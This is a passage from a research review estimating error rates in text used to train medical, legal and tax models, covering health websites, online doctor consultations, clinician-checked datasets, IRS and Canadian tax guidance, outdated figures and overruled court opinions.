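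Confusing quality with accuracy can change the headline figure. Fappa and Micheli report in their abstract that 16% to 49.6% of websites had inconsistent information, while their results section gives 16% to 45.5% for healthy eating. The 49.6% appears to be a quality score from one of the studies they reviewed. In that study, on diets for kidney disease, Lambert and colleagues rated 49.6% of the sites poor on DISCERN but found accurate information on 73.2% of the pages.

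Readability is an even weaker indicator of accuracy. The usual formulas estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs, mainly from word and sentence length, so a short false sentence can score well. Pages from careful publishers can score badly. In *Quality and Readability of Web-Based Information on Fluoride in Arabic*, government and academic sites had the best DISCERN scores of the four site types and were also the hardest to read.

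### How many sites contain inaccuracies

*Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019* (Stern, Georgsson and Carlsson, 2022) reviews 22 reports on websites and videos from the first year of the pandemic. In six of these, researchers compared the content with the scientific literature or with health agencies' guidelines. Inaccurate statements appeared on 28% to 58% of sites in four of the six reports, and on fewer than 10% in the other two.

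Differences in method may explain much of that gap. The 22 reports give no qualifications for 33 of the 46 assessors, and none states that the assessors were unaware of who had published each page. An assessor who knows that a page comes from a health ministry may judge it more leniently. COVID-19 was also a new disease, so some advice probably went out of date within months. These rates may be too high for subjects on which medical opinion is settled.

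Two studies checked online material about heart disease that people had opened, and each found misinformation in just under a quarter of the sites or items. In *The costs outweigh the benefits*, Jones, Mukamel and colleagues (2020) asked 212 students to search the web for advice on statins, which lower cholesterol, as if for an older relative who had a prescription but was unsure about taking it. Trained coders checked 980 of the pages, from 231 sites, against a fixed list of true and false claims, and found false claims on 52 sites (22.5%). In *Appropriate trust in online health information*, patients at high risk of heart disease viewed 1,194 items, of which 278 (23.3%) contained misinformation. More than a third of these items were on social media, so the close match between the two figures may be partly luck.

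The statin checklist had only four false claims, so a page with only other falsehoods would have passed. But a site counted if any of its pages contained one of the claims, so the share of pages with misinformation was probably lower than 22.5%.

The statin figures also give a rough idea of how much errors cluster. The average site carried 0.32 of the four false claims, or 8% of them. If each claim appeared independently with that probability, the share of sites with at least one would be

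1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.28,

and it would be higher still if some of the claims were more common than others. The actual share was 22.5%, so the claims did bunch together, but only moderately. An affected site had an average of 1.4.

*First insight into oral health misinformation in Jordan* reports a much higher rate, with misinformation on 193 of 320 web pages about dental health (60.3%).

#### Nutrition and weight loss

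Fappa and Micheli's range of 16% to 45.5% for healthy-eating sites combines two different counts. The 45.5% is the share of sites in an early study by Davison that had information inconsistent with Canadian standards. The 16% is from Sidnell and Nestel's study of advice for pregnant women, and covers only pages that were entirely inaccurate. Another 64% of their pages mixed accurate and inaccurate advice.

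Ostry and colleagues, who looked at healthy eating in general, and Storr and colleagues, who also studied pregnancy, reported mixed pages separately too. Fappa and Micheli give these results for the three studies:

| Study | Accurate | Mixed | Inaccurate | No relevant advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostry and colleagues, healthy eating | 31.0% | 24.8% | 10.3% | 33.9% |
| Storr and colleagues, pregnancy | 39.7% | 22.8% | 37.5% | Not reported |
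| Sidnell and Nestel, pregnancy | 18% | 64% | 16% | 2% |

The share with at least some inaccurate advice, which is the sum of the mixed and inaccurate columns, is 35%, 60% and 80%. In the first study, a third of the sites had nothing relevant to the guidelines. Of the remaining sites, 53% had at least some inaccurate advice.

Most of the text can be correct even when most pages contain faults. Sidnell and Nestel gave their pages an overall accuracy score of 83%, even though only 18% of the pages were both complete and accurate. A model trained on these pages would learn from far more correct advice than the 80% figure suggests.

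Modave and colleagues found unsubstantiated claims on 54% of the weight-loss sites they studied, and Cardel and colleagues found them on 94% of Spanish-language ones. Fappa and Micheli report these figures as rates of inconsistent information, but a claim can lack evidence without contradicting any guideline. The figures therefore don't show that weight-loss sites are two or three times worse than healthy-eating sites. They may well be worse, since all four weight-loss studies that assessed accuracy in Denniss and colleagues' review reached an unfavorable conclusion.

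#### Sites that are mostly wrong

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Analysis and Cross-Comparison Between English and Chinese Websites*, used a much stricter threshold. They studied pages about enlarged adenoids, the tissue behind the nose that can block a child's breathing, and counted the sites on which more than half of the information was inaccurate. These made up 14.81% of 135 English sites, 11.46% of the Chinese sites found with international search engines, and 14.68% of the Chinese sites found with mainland Chinese ones. They cite similar results for English pages on varicose veins (17%) and melanoma (14%).

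A site where a third of the statements were wrong would not appear in these figures, so they are compatible with the much higher rates from other studies. The adenoid figures also rest largely on one person's judgment. Two researchers tested the scoring on 20 sites and resolved their disagreements, and then one of them scored all 340 alone.

#### What a search engine leaves out

Nearly all these studies sampled pages that search engines rank highly, and researchers often removed the kinds of page most likely to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues excluded discussion boards and blogs by people without medical training. Several of the nutrition researchers excluded sites trying to sell a particular product. A general web crawl also collects such pages, so its error rate could be higher unless the developers filter them out.

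A crawl can also keep pages that their publishers have since changed or withdrawn. In the adenoid study, 14 links stopped working within a month.

Choosing the most visited sites would probably not help. Jiang and colleagues compared each site's estimated traffic with its score for medical content, which combines accuracy with coverage. The correlation was 0.09 for English sites and practically zero for both Chinese groups. Similarly, votes on Stack Overflow did little to distinguish secure from insecure code.

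### False statements and omissions

A page can receive a low accuracy score for omitting a useful treatment as well as for recommending a harmful one. Of the 47 accuracy studies that Denniss and colleagues found, 14 included completeness in their assessment. According to *Web-Based Information on Spinal Cord Stimulation*, the term "misinformation" can also cover information that is outdated or lacks critical detail, as well as information that is false.

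Where researchers counted omissions and inaccuracies separately, omissions were usually more common. Fappa and Micheli report that Sidnell and Nestel found this pattern in pregnancy advice about food, but not about supplements. On foods to avoid, 46% of pages had missing information and 9% were inaccurate. On foods to eat, 42% had missing information and 15% were inaccurate. On supplements, 21% had missing information and 29% were inaccurate.

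Different measures of the same material can give very different results. In England and Nicholls's study of sites on the gluten-free diet, the average site scored 6.7 out of 14 for content, but only 3.2% of sites gave wrong information about where gluten is found. The low average must have come mostly from missing information or other kinds of mistake, and missing information seems more likely.

The statin study had similar results. Jones and colleagues scored pages against a list of what an expert panel thought patients should be told, with points assigned to each item. Half of the pages earned less than 19% of the available points, and the best earned 77%. About 39% of the sites mentioned none of the listed side effects. Missing information was much more common than misinformation, which appeared on 22.5% of the sites.

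*Quality of Online Information on Patient-Specific Knee Arthroplasty* found that 31.3% of non-academic sites made inaccurate claims about knee replacements tailored to the individual patient, and 87.5% did not mention the possible disadvantages. No academic site made an inaccurate claim, but 30.9% left out the disadvantages, an omission that a count of false claims would miss.

Omissions still matter for training, because a fine-tuned model learns to repeat them. But experiments that train models on bad medical advice usually use false examples, so the rate of false statements is the better figure to compare with them. In the studies that count false statements separately from omissions, that rate ranges from zero for academic sites on knee replacement to about 31% for non-academic sites on the same subject.

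### Treatments that no guideline lists

Reviewers sometimes count a claim as false only because it is absent from the guidelines. Jiang and colleagues graded each site against a clinical guideline and two medical reference works. The least accurate English sites offered homeopathic or herbal treatments, which no official guideline recommends. Many Chinese sites described traditional Chinese medicine, which the researchers marked as inaccurate for the same reason, although they cite a meta-analysis suggesting that some of these treatments may help.

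They use this to explain why the Chinese sites had a lower average accuracy score than the English ones, even though slightly fewer of them were mostly inaccurate. Many Chinese sites may have lost some marks for mentioning traditional medicine, which would lower their average without making most of their content inaccurate. If so, part of the measured gap between the two languages reflects which treatments the guidelines cover.

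Marking down unlisted treatments makes sense for checking whether patients will read about recommended care, but it is less useful for estimating how many false statements a corpus contains. A statement that some parents give their children a certain herb may be true, even if the claim that the herb shrinks the adenoids is false or has never been properly tested. A homeopathic remedy with no plausible effect would also receive the same mark as a herbal one with some supporting trials.

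The weight-loss figures have a similar weakness, because an unsubstantiated claim may later turn out to be right. To address this, reviewers could record whether each statement agrees with the guideline, contradicts it, or concerns something the guideline does not cover. Without that breakdown, rates that include unlisted treatments are best read as upper estimates of the false statements the reviewers were looking for.

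### Government, commercial, news and personal sites

Sites run by professional or academic organizations tend to be the most accurate and commercial sites the least, but there are many exceptions. In Denniss and colleagues' review, five studies found that professional organizations or academic institutions provided the most accurate information, four found that commercial sites did worse than others, and five found no difference between types of publisher.

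Fappa and Micheli report that medical sites had correct information about diets related to particular illnesses in 51% of cases, compared with 13% to 16% for other sites. The remaining 49% for medical sites may include missing information as well as errors. Among sites owned by alternative health practitioners, 80% contained inaccuracies.

#### Government sites

In the COVID-19 reports, government pages were among the least likely to contain inaccurate statements, according to Stern and colleagues. Results for nutrition are less consistent. Denniss and colleagues found one study in which government sites were the most accurate and another in which they were the least.

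Government sites in the adenoid study varied widely in quality. English government sites averaged 8.2 out of 15 for medical content, close to professional organizations (8.6) and well above commercial sites (4.5). Government sites found through mainland Chinese search engines averaged only 3.4, the lowest of any type in that group. The paper's text describes government sites as better than most others in that group, but its own table contradicts this. Each of these government groups had only seven or eight sites, so a few pages could have changed the averages. Many of the other Chinese government sites in the study belonged to cities, counties or districts, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that these lacked medical staff to write or check the pages.

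A government publisher also doesn't guarantee a rigorous method. Oxman and Paulsen (2019), in *Who can you trust?*, looked for free health sites that base their treatment information on systematic reviews, which collect and appraise all the relevant studies on a question. Only three of the 35 sites they considered met all their criteria. They rejected 26, including pages of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Canadian government, for not explicitly relying on systematic reviews. Readers of those 26 sites could not tell how the publishers had chosen the information, but this doesn't show that the information was wrong.

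#### News and personal sites

One report on COVID-19 material found that news sites were especially likely to contain inaccurate statements, and another found that they were especially unlikely to. The category covers national newspapers as well as outlets that regularly promote false cures. *Advertising Payments to News Websites That Publish Health Misinformation* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 1,229 news sites as publishing health misinformation. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of sites the company had examined.

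Pages by independent users did badly in three of the COVID-19 reports. In nutrition, blogs were the least accurate type of site in two studies and the most accurate in one. That category would include both a dietitian's blog and one by someone selling a diet plan.

The Jordanian study reports that people without professional training published 95.9% of the pages with oral-health misinformation. They may also have published most of the accurate pages, so this figure alone doesn't show how reliable they are as publishers.

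Selecting pages by publisher would probably still reduce the errors in a training corpus. The clearest gain would come from removing alternative-medicine and commercial sites, which also fits Jia and colleagues' findings about the sources of web text that supports disputed medical claims.

### Doctors' answers to patients online

Developers use online consultations because they already have the form developers need, a patient's question followed by a doctor's answer. No one appears to have published an audit of how accurate the answers are in the most widely used English collections, HealthCareMagic-100k, iCliniq-10k and MedDialog. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests for medical models, lists 111,996 exchanges in HealthCareMagic-100k and 7,231 in iCliniq-10k, and includes both as tests in which a model has to write the doctor's reply.

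These collections also share sources. According to *Medical Question Summarization with Entity-driven Contrastive Learning* (2023), the English part of MedDialog has 226,395 samples from HealthCareMagic and 31,064 from iCliniq, so 88% of it comes from HealthCareMagic. Auditing a few hundred answers from that site would give an estimated error rate for most of the English consultation text that medical models have in common.

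Papers on some Chinese collections at least state their assumptions. *Building a Chinese Medical Dialogue System* (2024) says that the doctors on its source sites are of high quality and "provide accurate responses". The cleaning it describes removed entries with a missing question or answer and entries shorter than ten characters, which left 472,418 exchanges. *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset* (2023), which describes a larger collection, warns that doctors may make mistakes online, partly because patients give incomplete information, and that automatic extraction may add errors. It also says the collection is too large for medical experts to check by hand, although a random sample would have been enough to estimate the error rate.

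#### Test patients

The closest thing to an error rate for online doctors comes from a study that used people posing as patients. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2024) trained ten people to present one of two common complaints, hives or a child's diarrhea. These people contacted 594 doctors in China by text message, half on platforms run by public hospitals and half on Haodf, a large private platform. The researchers had written the cases, so they knew the correct diagnosis.

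Consultations on Haodf produced an accurate diagnosis 91.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% on the public platforms. The doctors in both groups worked at large public hospitals, so the difference may come more from pay, time and platform design than from medical knowledge. Haodf doctors asked a median of 29% of the questions the guidelines recommend, compared with 17% for doctors on the public platforms.

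Prescriptions did far worse, with only 33.6% appropriate on Haodf and 12.0% on the public platforms. To count as appropriate, a prescription had to name a suitable drug, the dose and how long to take it. Song and colleagues say that most prescriptions lacked at least one of these, and suggest that doctors stay vague to avoid risk when they can't examine the patient. Many of these failures were therefore omissions, so the two-thirds failure rate on Haodf overstates how often its doctors recommended the wrong treatment.

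The error rate of about 8% for diagnoses on Haodf is probably lower than the rate for online medicine in general, since both conditions are common and easy to recognize from a description or photograph. The figures also cover only the 321 consultations in which the doctor gave a diagnosis, a prescription or a referral. The other 273 may be useless as training examples, but they are less likely to contain a false medical claim.

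#### Real consultations scored by criteria

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, assessed replies that doctors had given to real patients on another Chinese platform, JD Health. They selected 5,620 consultations with a medically demanding moment and at least one relevant image from the patient. For each one, an AI model drafted a list of criteria and physicians revised it. A reply earns points for desirable content, such as advice to have a test, and loses points for unsafe or unsupported statements. The score is

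(points earned − points lost) ÷ (all points available for desirable content),

with negative results counted as zero.

On a sample of 200 cases, the doctors' original replies scored 50 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues then asked physicians to answer the same cases with ample time and reference materials, and these new replies scored 60. Doctors on the platform are expected to respond within about 20 seconds, so haste probably explains part of the difference.

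A low score can come from omissions as well as errors, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of what the doctors wrote was wrong. If a case offers 20 points for desirable content, a reply that earns 10 and contains no mistakes scores 50, and so does one that earns 16 and loses 6 for an unsafe recommendation. The doctors' replies had fewer penalties than those of the best AI models in the comparison, but some of the models covered more of the desirable content. This suggests that omissions account for much of the doctors' shortfall.

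The score also depends on who grades. Physicians scored the same set of AI-written replies about seven points higher than AI models did. The criteria may also have favored the doctor's original reply, despite later revisions, because the AI model that drafted them had seen that reply.

#### False assumptions in the questions

Patients' questions contain errors too. The Reddit forum r/AskDocs marks replies from verified clinicians, and its moderators remove pseudoscientific advice. *MedRedFlag* (2026) draws on 33,090 question-and-answer pairs from this forum and presents more than 1,100 in which the clinician had to correct a mistaken assumption before giving useful advice.

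A model fine-tuned on these pairs of patient questions and clinician answers learns to produce the clinician's correction. In continued pretraining, it also learns to predict the patient's mistaken statement, though the correction follows soon after. An audit of consultation data should therefore report errors in questions and answers separately.

### Question-and-answer sets that clinicians have checked

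The largest check of medical training data covers a set prepared for a model called SafeMed-R1. According to *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians from 14 specialties spent two months reviewing 362,130 candidate items, each with a question, an answer and written-out reasoning. At the end, 311,088 items remained, about 14% fewer than at the start.

The paper gives several other figures that could be mistaken for an error rate. It reports that 81% of the retained items needed no edits, 16% were revised, and 3% were removed because their faults couldn't be fixed. Retained items can't include removed ones, so these percentages probably refer to an earlier stage. Among items with complete scoring records, 0.44% received the lowest mark for medical accuracy. Physicians may have revised an item for its wording or reasoning, and an item with a minor error could have avoided the lowest mark. The true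 rate of medical errors could therefore be well above 0.44% and still be far below 16%.

Smaller checks suggest that the error rate depends on how much screening the material has already had. *ClinicalBench* (2026) used a language model to write 400 reference answers from hospital notes, with no physician involved. After a pilot check, its developers corrected the 54 answers (13.5%) with the most egregious errors, so others probably remained. For *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), medical experts reviewed 1,000 series of questions about hospital discharge summaries and removed 33. In the rest, they revised 101 of the 8,036 answers labeled correct (1.3%) because they did not fully match the summaries. The revision rate was 5.3% for questions about which part of a summary supported the answer.

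MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, has had a more limited check. For the experiment in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), researchers drew 500 questions and had a model invent a false claim for each. A physician then checked whether the claims were suitable and rejected the material for six questions. Some of the invented claims were true, and one question had been drawn twice. The other rejections were due to faults in MedQuAD itself, where the question was not medical or the answer did not address it. Such obvious defects therefore affected about 1% of the sample or less. But the physician was not auditing the original answers, so a subtle medical error could easily have gone unnoticed.

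Test questions have faults too. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practicing physician read samples from four widely used sets and found many questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer because an image or a unit was missing. One question asks for the "screening area" for the eye disease trachoma, but the answer choices are age groups. The paper also describes some answers as incomplete or clinically misleading but gives no rate.

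### Clinical notes and medical literature

Hospital notes need a different kind of check from web pages. A guideline can show that a recommended dose is too high, but it can't show that a patient never had an operation listed in the record. To catch that error, a reviewer has to check with the patient, the test results or another independent source. *MedGuards* (2026), which describes a system for finding and correcting errors in medical text, reports that suitable annotated data are scarce because annotation takes substantial clinical expertise.

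Reviewers for *EHRNote-ChatQA* and *ClinicalBench* compared the answers with the notes and treated the notes as correct, so their checks don't measure how often the notes themselves are wrong. If a discharge summary names the wrong drug, an answer that repeats the name would pass the check.

Copying also makes errors harder to count. Doctors often start a new note by copying the previous one and editing it, so a sentence such as "the patient has a fever" may stay in the notes for days after it stops being true. A reviewer who reads each note separately may miss the error. The count also depends on whether the reviewer counts sentences or notes, because one uncorrected sentence can make several notes wrong. Removing duplicate text before training would delete some of these repeats, but it could keep an outdated copy and lose the information about when the statement was true.

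Journal articles make up nearly all of the text used for Meditron's continued pretraining, and the error rates for websites don't apply to them. Researchers write these articles for other specialists, and reviewers have usually read them before publication. Their errors also take different forms. A trial may report a benefit that larger trials later fail to find, or a journal may retract a paper because its data were unreliable. In both cases the text is fluent and technically competent, and a layperson would have little chance of spotting the problem.

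Retraction is the easier case to measure, because the journal publishes a notice. A developer can match the papers in a corpus against a list of retractions and calculate the retracted share by paper or by token. The result would be a minimum for unreliable papers, since many are never retracted. It would also include some sound material, because a retracted paper may describe the disease and earlier research correctly even if its own results are worthless.

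Outdated findings are harder to count. A paper from 1990 can accurately report what its authors observed and still recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. To count them, a reviewer would have to compare each recommendation with current guidelines and decide whether the paper's date makes its age clear enough. Keeping only the newest version of each document, as the developers of MedGuideX did with guidelines, would not help much, because research papers seldom have newer versions.

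## How often is legal and tax guidance wrong?

Researchers have measured how often tax agencies give wrong answers by telephone, legal databases mislabel court decisions, and readers misunderstand official guidance. None of these figures is an error rate for text that a developer might use to train a model. In the health studies, reviewers checked the pages themselves for errors, but few legal or tax studies have included such a check.

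*Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) reviews studies of the accuracy of guidance from the IRS, the US tax agency. It gives percentages for telephone answers, but only examples of misleading statements for the IRS's written publications. The studies described below did not sample free legal websites, legal forums or law-firm articles, so their figures can't be used as error rates for those sources. For court opinions, the useful figure would be the share that no longer state current law.

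### Answers by telephone

Neither spoken advice nor the tax returns that paid preparers complete for clients are a corpus, but tests of telephone advice are still of some use here because the people who answer presumably work from their agency's written guidance. An agent can misread a correct page, or know that a page is out of date and give the right answer anyway, so the error rate on the telephone could be higher or lower than the rate in the text.

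In the United States, the published error rates are fairly low. Cauble lists accuracy figures for the IRS helpline for eight years between 2008 and 2019, taken from reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The helpline answered between 90.3% and 95.6% of tax-law questions correctly, so between 4.4% and 9.7% of its answers were wrong.

Auditors in Canada got much worse results. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), they made 167 calls to the country's tax agency between February and May 2025. They asked general questions, which an agent could answer without opening anyone's file. They also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each of three subjects, and scored general questions separately from questions about the caller's own account. These are the shares of accurate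 answers:

| Subject | Auditors' own questions | General questions in recorded calls | Account questions in recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The agency had reported accuracy of over 87% every year since 2019. That is easier to reconcile with the audit than it looks, because only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer are general. In the others, people ask about things like an error code on the agency's website or the progress of an application. If the same split applies to individual taxes, the recorded calls imply an overall accuracy of

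0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 93% ≈ 84%.

The auditors also rechecked a sample of the agency's own evaluations, and there too they rated 84% of the individual tax calls as accurate. A good overall score can therefore hide poor answers about the law. A tax corpus could have the same problem, because pages about office hours, forms and mailing addresses might lower the average error rate without making the legal explanations more reliable.

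Agents did much worse on the auditors' questions about individual taxes (17%) than on real callers' general questions (50%), and the reason is less clear. The auditors may have chosen harder questions. The 50% is also very uncertain because it is based on only about ten calls, a fifth of the 51 recordings.

Omissions were common, as on health pages. Of the answers to the auditors' questions about benefits, 56% were accurate but only 33% were complete.

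The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six questions, and it got two right. According to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), Charlie followed rules and did not generate new text. It presumably chose from replies that agency staff had written, so this part of the audit comes closest to testing written guidance. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the guidance was wrong, because a chatbot can choose a correct reply to a different question. Six questions are also far too few to estimate an error rate, since two correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy from about 4% to 78%.

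### Official guidance that simplifies the law

Tax agencies write much of their guidance for people who will never read a statute. Blank and Osofsky (2022), in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, distinguish formal law, such as statutes and regulations, from informal explanations, such as publications, website answers to common questions, and virtual assistants. These explanations are not the law, but a developer who wants a model to answer the public would naturally choose them because they are in plain language. Cauble explains that taxpayers who make a mistake by following them still owe the tax and interest if an audit uncovers the mistake, and sometimes penalties.

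*Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2017) examines what happens when the government explains complicated law as if it were simple. In a summary for the University of Miami's *Smart Takes* (2016), Blank and Osofsky describe how IRS publications turn ambiguous or contested law into seemingly simple statements and leave out exceptions and details. Some of these simplifications favor the government and others favor taxpayers, but they don't cancel out for any particular reader.

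One of Cauble's examples concerns a woman who wins a refrigerator in a raffle and asks the organizers to send it to a friend. Legally, she has received the prize and then given it away, so she must count its value as income. In Publication 525, the IRS correctly tells readers to leave out a prize's value if they "refuse to accept a prize". But the publication doesn't explain what happens when a winner redirects a prize, and the woman could easily believe that she had refused it. In a similar case in 1958, the IRS ruled that a game-show contestant owed tax on a cash prize that went straight to a charity at his request, but few people without legal training would find that ruling.

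Other simplifications are hard to classify as right or wrong. In Publication 502, the IRS rules out a medical deduction for a trip taken merely for a change in environment, even on a doctor's advice. The courts have been less consistent. In 1954, the US Tax Court let a married couple deduct trips to Florida because sunlight relieved each spouse's particular illness. Three years later, a federal appeals court refused the deduction to a retired man with hardened arteries who spent winters in warm places and summers in cool ones on his cardiologist's advice. Cauble considers it uncertain whether a stroke patient with breathing difficulties could deduct a trip out of a city during wildfire smoke, but she thinks the case law gives him a better chance than the IRS's wording suggests.

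An audit of tax guidance would therefore need a category for contested law. If reviewers had to choose between true and false, they would disagree about passages on contested law, and the error rate would depend partly on who the reviewers were.

#### How readers understand the guidance

Cauble tested the effect of these passages in a survey of 2,191 US adults. Each person read about a taxpayer in one of four situations, along with one of three forms of guidance. The guidance was text from an IRS publication, an invented conversation with the helpline, or screens from the Interactive Tax Assistant, an IRS web tool that asks set questions and then displays an answer. Across the twelve resulting groups, the share who drew a wrong or at least doubtful conclusion ranged from 29% to 95%.

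People's confidence did not indicate whether they had understood. Among those who were mistaken or possibly mistaken, between 53% and 75% of each group were very or extremely confident. Among those who were probably right, the range was 53% to 76%.

These are percentages of readers, and they come from passages that Cauble selected because people could misread them. They would greatly overstate the share of misleading text in IRS publications as a whole. Simplification can also help readers. Cauble cites an older experiment in which accounting students read either a section of the tax code or a commercial publisher's explanation of it. The students who read the explanation answered more questions correctly and worked faster.

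The survey still matters for training data, because developers often use a language model to turn documents into questions and answers. That model has to interpret the guidance, as Cauble's respondents did. If it generates an answer from Publication 525 saying that the raffle winner owes nothing, the training example will be false. An audit of the source documents would miss the error, because the publication contains no false sentence.

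The Interactive Tax Assistant's replies already have the question-and-answer form that supervised fine-tuning requires, but they often contain fewer exceptions than the publications do, and on some subjects they omit them all. This helps people to whom no exception applies, because they have less to misread, but it misleads people who qualify for one.

Simplifications also spread beyond the agency. Tax professionals who answer questions from users of TurboTax, a tax-filing program, often restate IRS publications, and charities may use the same publications to train volunteers. A corpus that combines official and commercial tax pages could therefore repeat the same misleading statement many times. A developer would not catch the error by comparing several of these sites, because they would all have copied it from the same source.

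### Text that becomes wrong without an edit

Legal text usually goes out of date because a legislature amends the law, and even a small rate of change adds up. Suppose that 3% of the rules explained in a corpus change each year, and that nobody updates the pages. After ten years, the share of the explanations that are out of date would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

If the corpus contained equal amounts of text from each of the past ten years, about 14% of it would be out of date. The 3% is only an assumption, and the true rate surely varies widely between fields such as tax and contract law. But the calculation shows that a corpus can have a substantial error rate even if every author was careful.

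A sentence that states the year, such as "the limit for 2019 was $500", usually stays true after the rule changes, but a retroactive law can make it false. A January 2020 IRS news release, included in a public dataset on Hugging Face, describes such a law. Since the start of 2018, tax-exempt organizations had owed tax on certain employee benefits, including parking. In December 2019 Congress repealed the rule back to its start date, and organizations that had paid could claim refunds. A 2018 article telling a charity that it owed this tax was correct when published but is now wrong, even about 2018.

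#### A page whose figures expire each year

The IRS adjusts dozens of amounts for inflation every autumn. The best known is the standard deduction, which most people subtract from their income before calculating their tax. In October 2024 the IRS (2024) set it at $15,000 for a single person for tax year 2025, $400 more than the year before. The following July, Congress raised the amount for the year already under way. The IRS (2025) then announced $15,750 for 2025 and $16,100 for 2026. *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026) reports that it will be $16,600 for 2027.

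Now suppose that an accountant's website posted a page in late 2024 under the heading "Current tax amounts", with the eight figures for 2025 shown below, and never changed it. The later columns come from the IRS's 2025 announcement and Higham's article:

| Item | On the page | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction, single person | $15,000 | $16,100 | $16,600 |
| Largest earned income credit, three or more children | $8,046 | $8,231 | $8,496 |
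| Largest adoption credit | $17,280 | $17,670 | $18,250 |
| Estate tax exclusion | $13,990,000 | $15,000,000 | $15,480,000 |
| Health flexible spending limit | $3,300 | $3,400 | $3,500 |
| Annual gift exclusion | $19,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |
| Income at which the Lifetime Learning Credit starts to shrink, single person | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Personal exemption | $0 | $0 | $0 |

All eight figures were right when the page appeared. One, the standard deduction, was wrong after July 2025. Five (63%) are wrong for 2026, and six (75%) will be wrong for 2027. Counting pages instead of figures would give an error rate of 0% before the 2025 law and 100% after it.

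The number of figures that become wrong depends heavily on the heading. If the accountant had written "Amounts for tax year 2025", only the standard deduction would ever have become wrong. The other seven figures would still be correct for 2025, even in a corpus collected in 2030. A model trained on the page could still give an outdated answer if it failed to connect the amounts with the year, but that would be a failure of learning, not an error in the text.

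The correct standard deduction also depends on why someone is asking. In December 2026, a single filer would use $15,750 to correct a 2025 return, $16,100 to prepare a 2026 return, and $16,600 to plan for 2027. Someone who used $15,000 for 2026, and whose last dollars of income fell in the 12% bracket, would overpay by $132 (12% of $1,100). A layperson would have no reason to suspect the $15,000 figure.

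According to the IRS (2026), the adjustments for 2027 affect almost 70 tax provisions, some of which contain several figures. A corpus that includes several years of announcements will contain several values for each figure.

The dataset on Hugging Face includes a January 2020 release in which the IRS gave the maximum earned income credit for a family with children as $6,557. For 2026 the maximum is $8,231. The release has a date at the top, but the sentence with the amount doesn't name a tax year. If a developer splits the release into shorter passages for training, the amount may end up in a passage without the date.

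The IRS now warns on its October 2024 release that the document "may not reflect current law, policies or procedures." A copy made before the IRS added this notice would lack it, and a program that strips repeated banners from web pages might delete it.

#### Outdated pages on an official site

Agencies sometimes leave expired rules on pages that are supposed to be current. During the 2019 filing season, GAO found that at least four translations of an IRS page about the basics of the tax system (Chinese, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese) gave the filing requirements for tax year 2016 instead of 2018. It also found content in the wrong language on at least six translations of an English page.

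The cause was mostly organizational. One office posts the translations, but other divisions are responsible for the content, and the office can't correct or remove anything without a division's permission. IRS officials had not known the pages were out of date. They told GAO that the divisions might not have realized they should update the translations along with the English pages.

This count of faults is the closest any of these studies comes to checking official tax text for errors, but it can't be turned into an error rate for the whole site. It does suggest that translated guidance could be less current than the English original. A developer collecting tax text in Vietnamese might get older rules than one collecting it in English from the same website on the same day.

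Measuring the error rate of official pages would not be especially hard. In October 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency told a parliamentary committee that its newer chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 of its web pages, up from 6,000 (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). A random sample of about 400 of them would be enough to estimate the share with errors to within five percentage points. Tax specialists would have to check each sampled page against the law as it stood on a fixed date.

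### Overruled decisions

Court opinions go out of date when a later court rejects them, but their text doesn't show this. Lawyers therefore use a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. A negative label may mean that the later court overruled the case or gave it milder treatment, such as criticism.

Citators often disagree about whether a later decision treated an earlier one negatively. *Is it a “Good” Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews law librarian Paul Hellyer's comparison of three commercial citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Hellyer examined 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one citator had labeled the treatment negative. All three agreed on that label in only 53 pairs, so they disagreed on 85% (beSpacific, *Is it a “Good” Case?*).

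Hellyer also judged the labels himself, because disagreement between the services doesn't show which one is wrong. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. The true rates of missed cases could be higher, because the sample left out any negative treatment that all three services missed. But mislabeling includes errors of degree, and a lawyer who saw the wrong negative label would at least know to read the later decision.

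Hellyer's figures measure the accuracy of the labels, not how many opinions in a legal corpus are bad law. Estimating that number would require a random sample of opinions and a judgment on whether each one still holds. The comparison does show that a developer could not reliably clean a case-law collection with one of these services, because a filter that missed a third of the negative treatments would leave many rejected opinions in place. Niedringhaus adds that one misidentified relationship can lead to errors in others.

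Deleting every opinion with a negative label would also remove good material. A higher court may reject one point in a long opinion and leave the rest intact, and an overturned opinion may be needed to understand the decision that replaced it. Adding an accurate note about the later decision would probably be better than deleting the opinion.

### Correct in one place and wrong in another

Suppose one US state gives landlords 14 days to return a tenant's deposit and a neighboring state gives them 30. A forum reply that says "your landlord has 14 days" is correct in the first state but not the second. If neither the question nor the reply names the state, a reviewer cannot tell whether the reply is correct, and a model trained on it may repeat the 14-day deadline to tenants in any state.

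Federal law varies less from place to place, but it is not uniform either. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that refused the deduction for the retired man's seasonal trips, binds the lower federal courts in seven states. Courts elsewhere can disagree until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the question. An article that presents one circuit's position as "the law" may therefore be accurate for its author's clients but misleading for most other readers.

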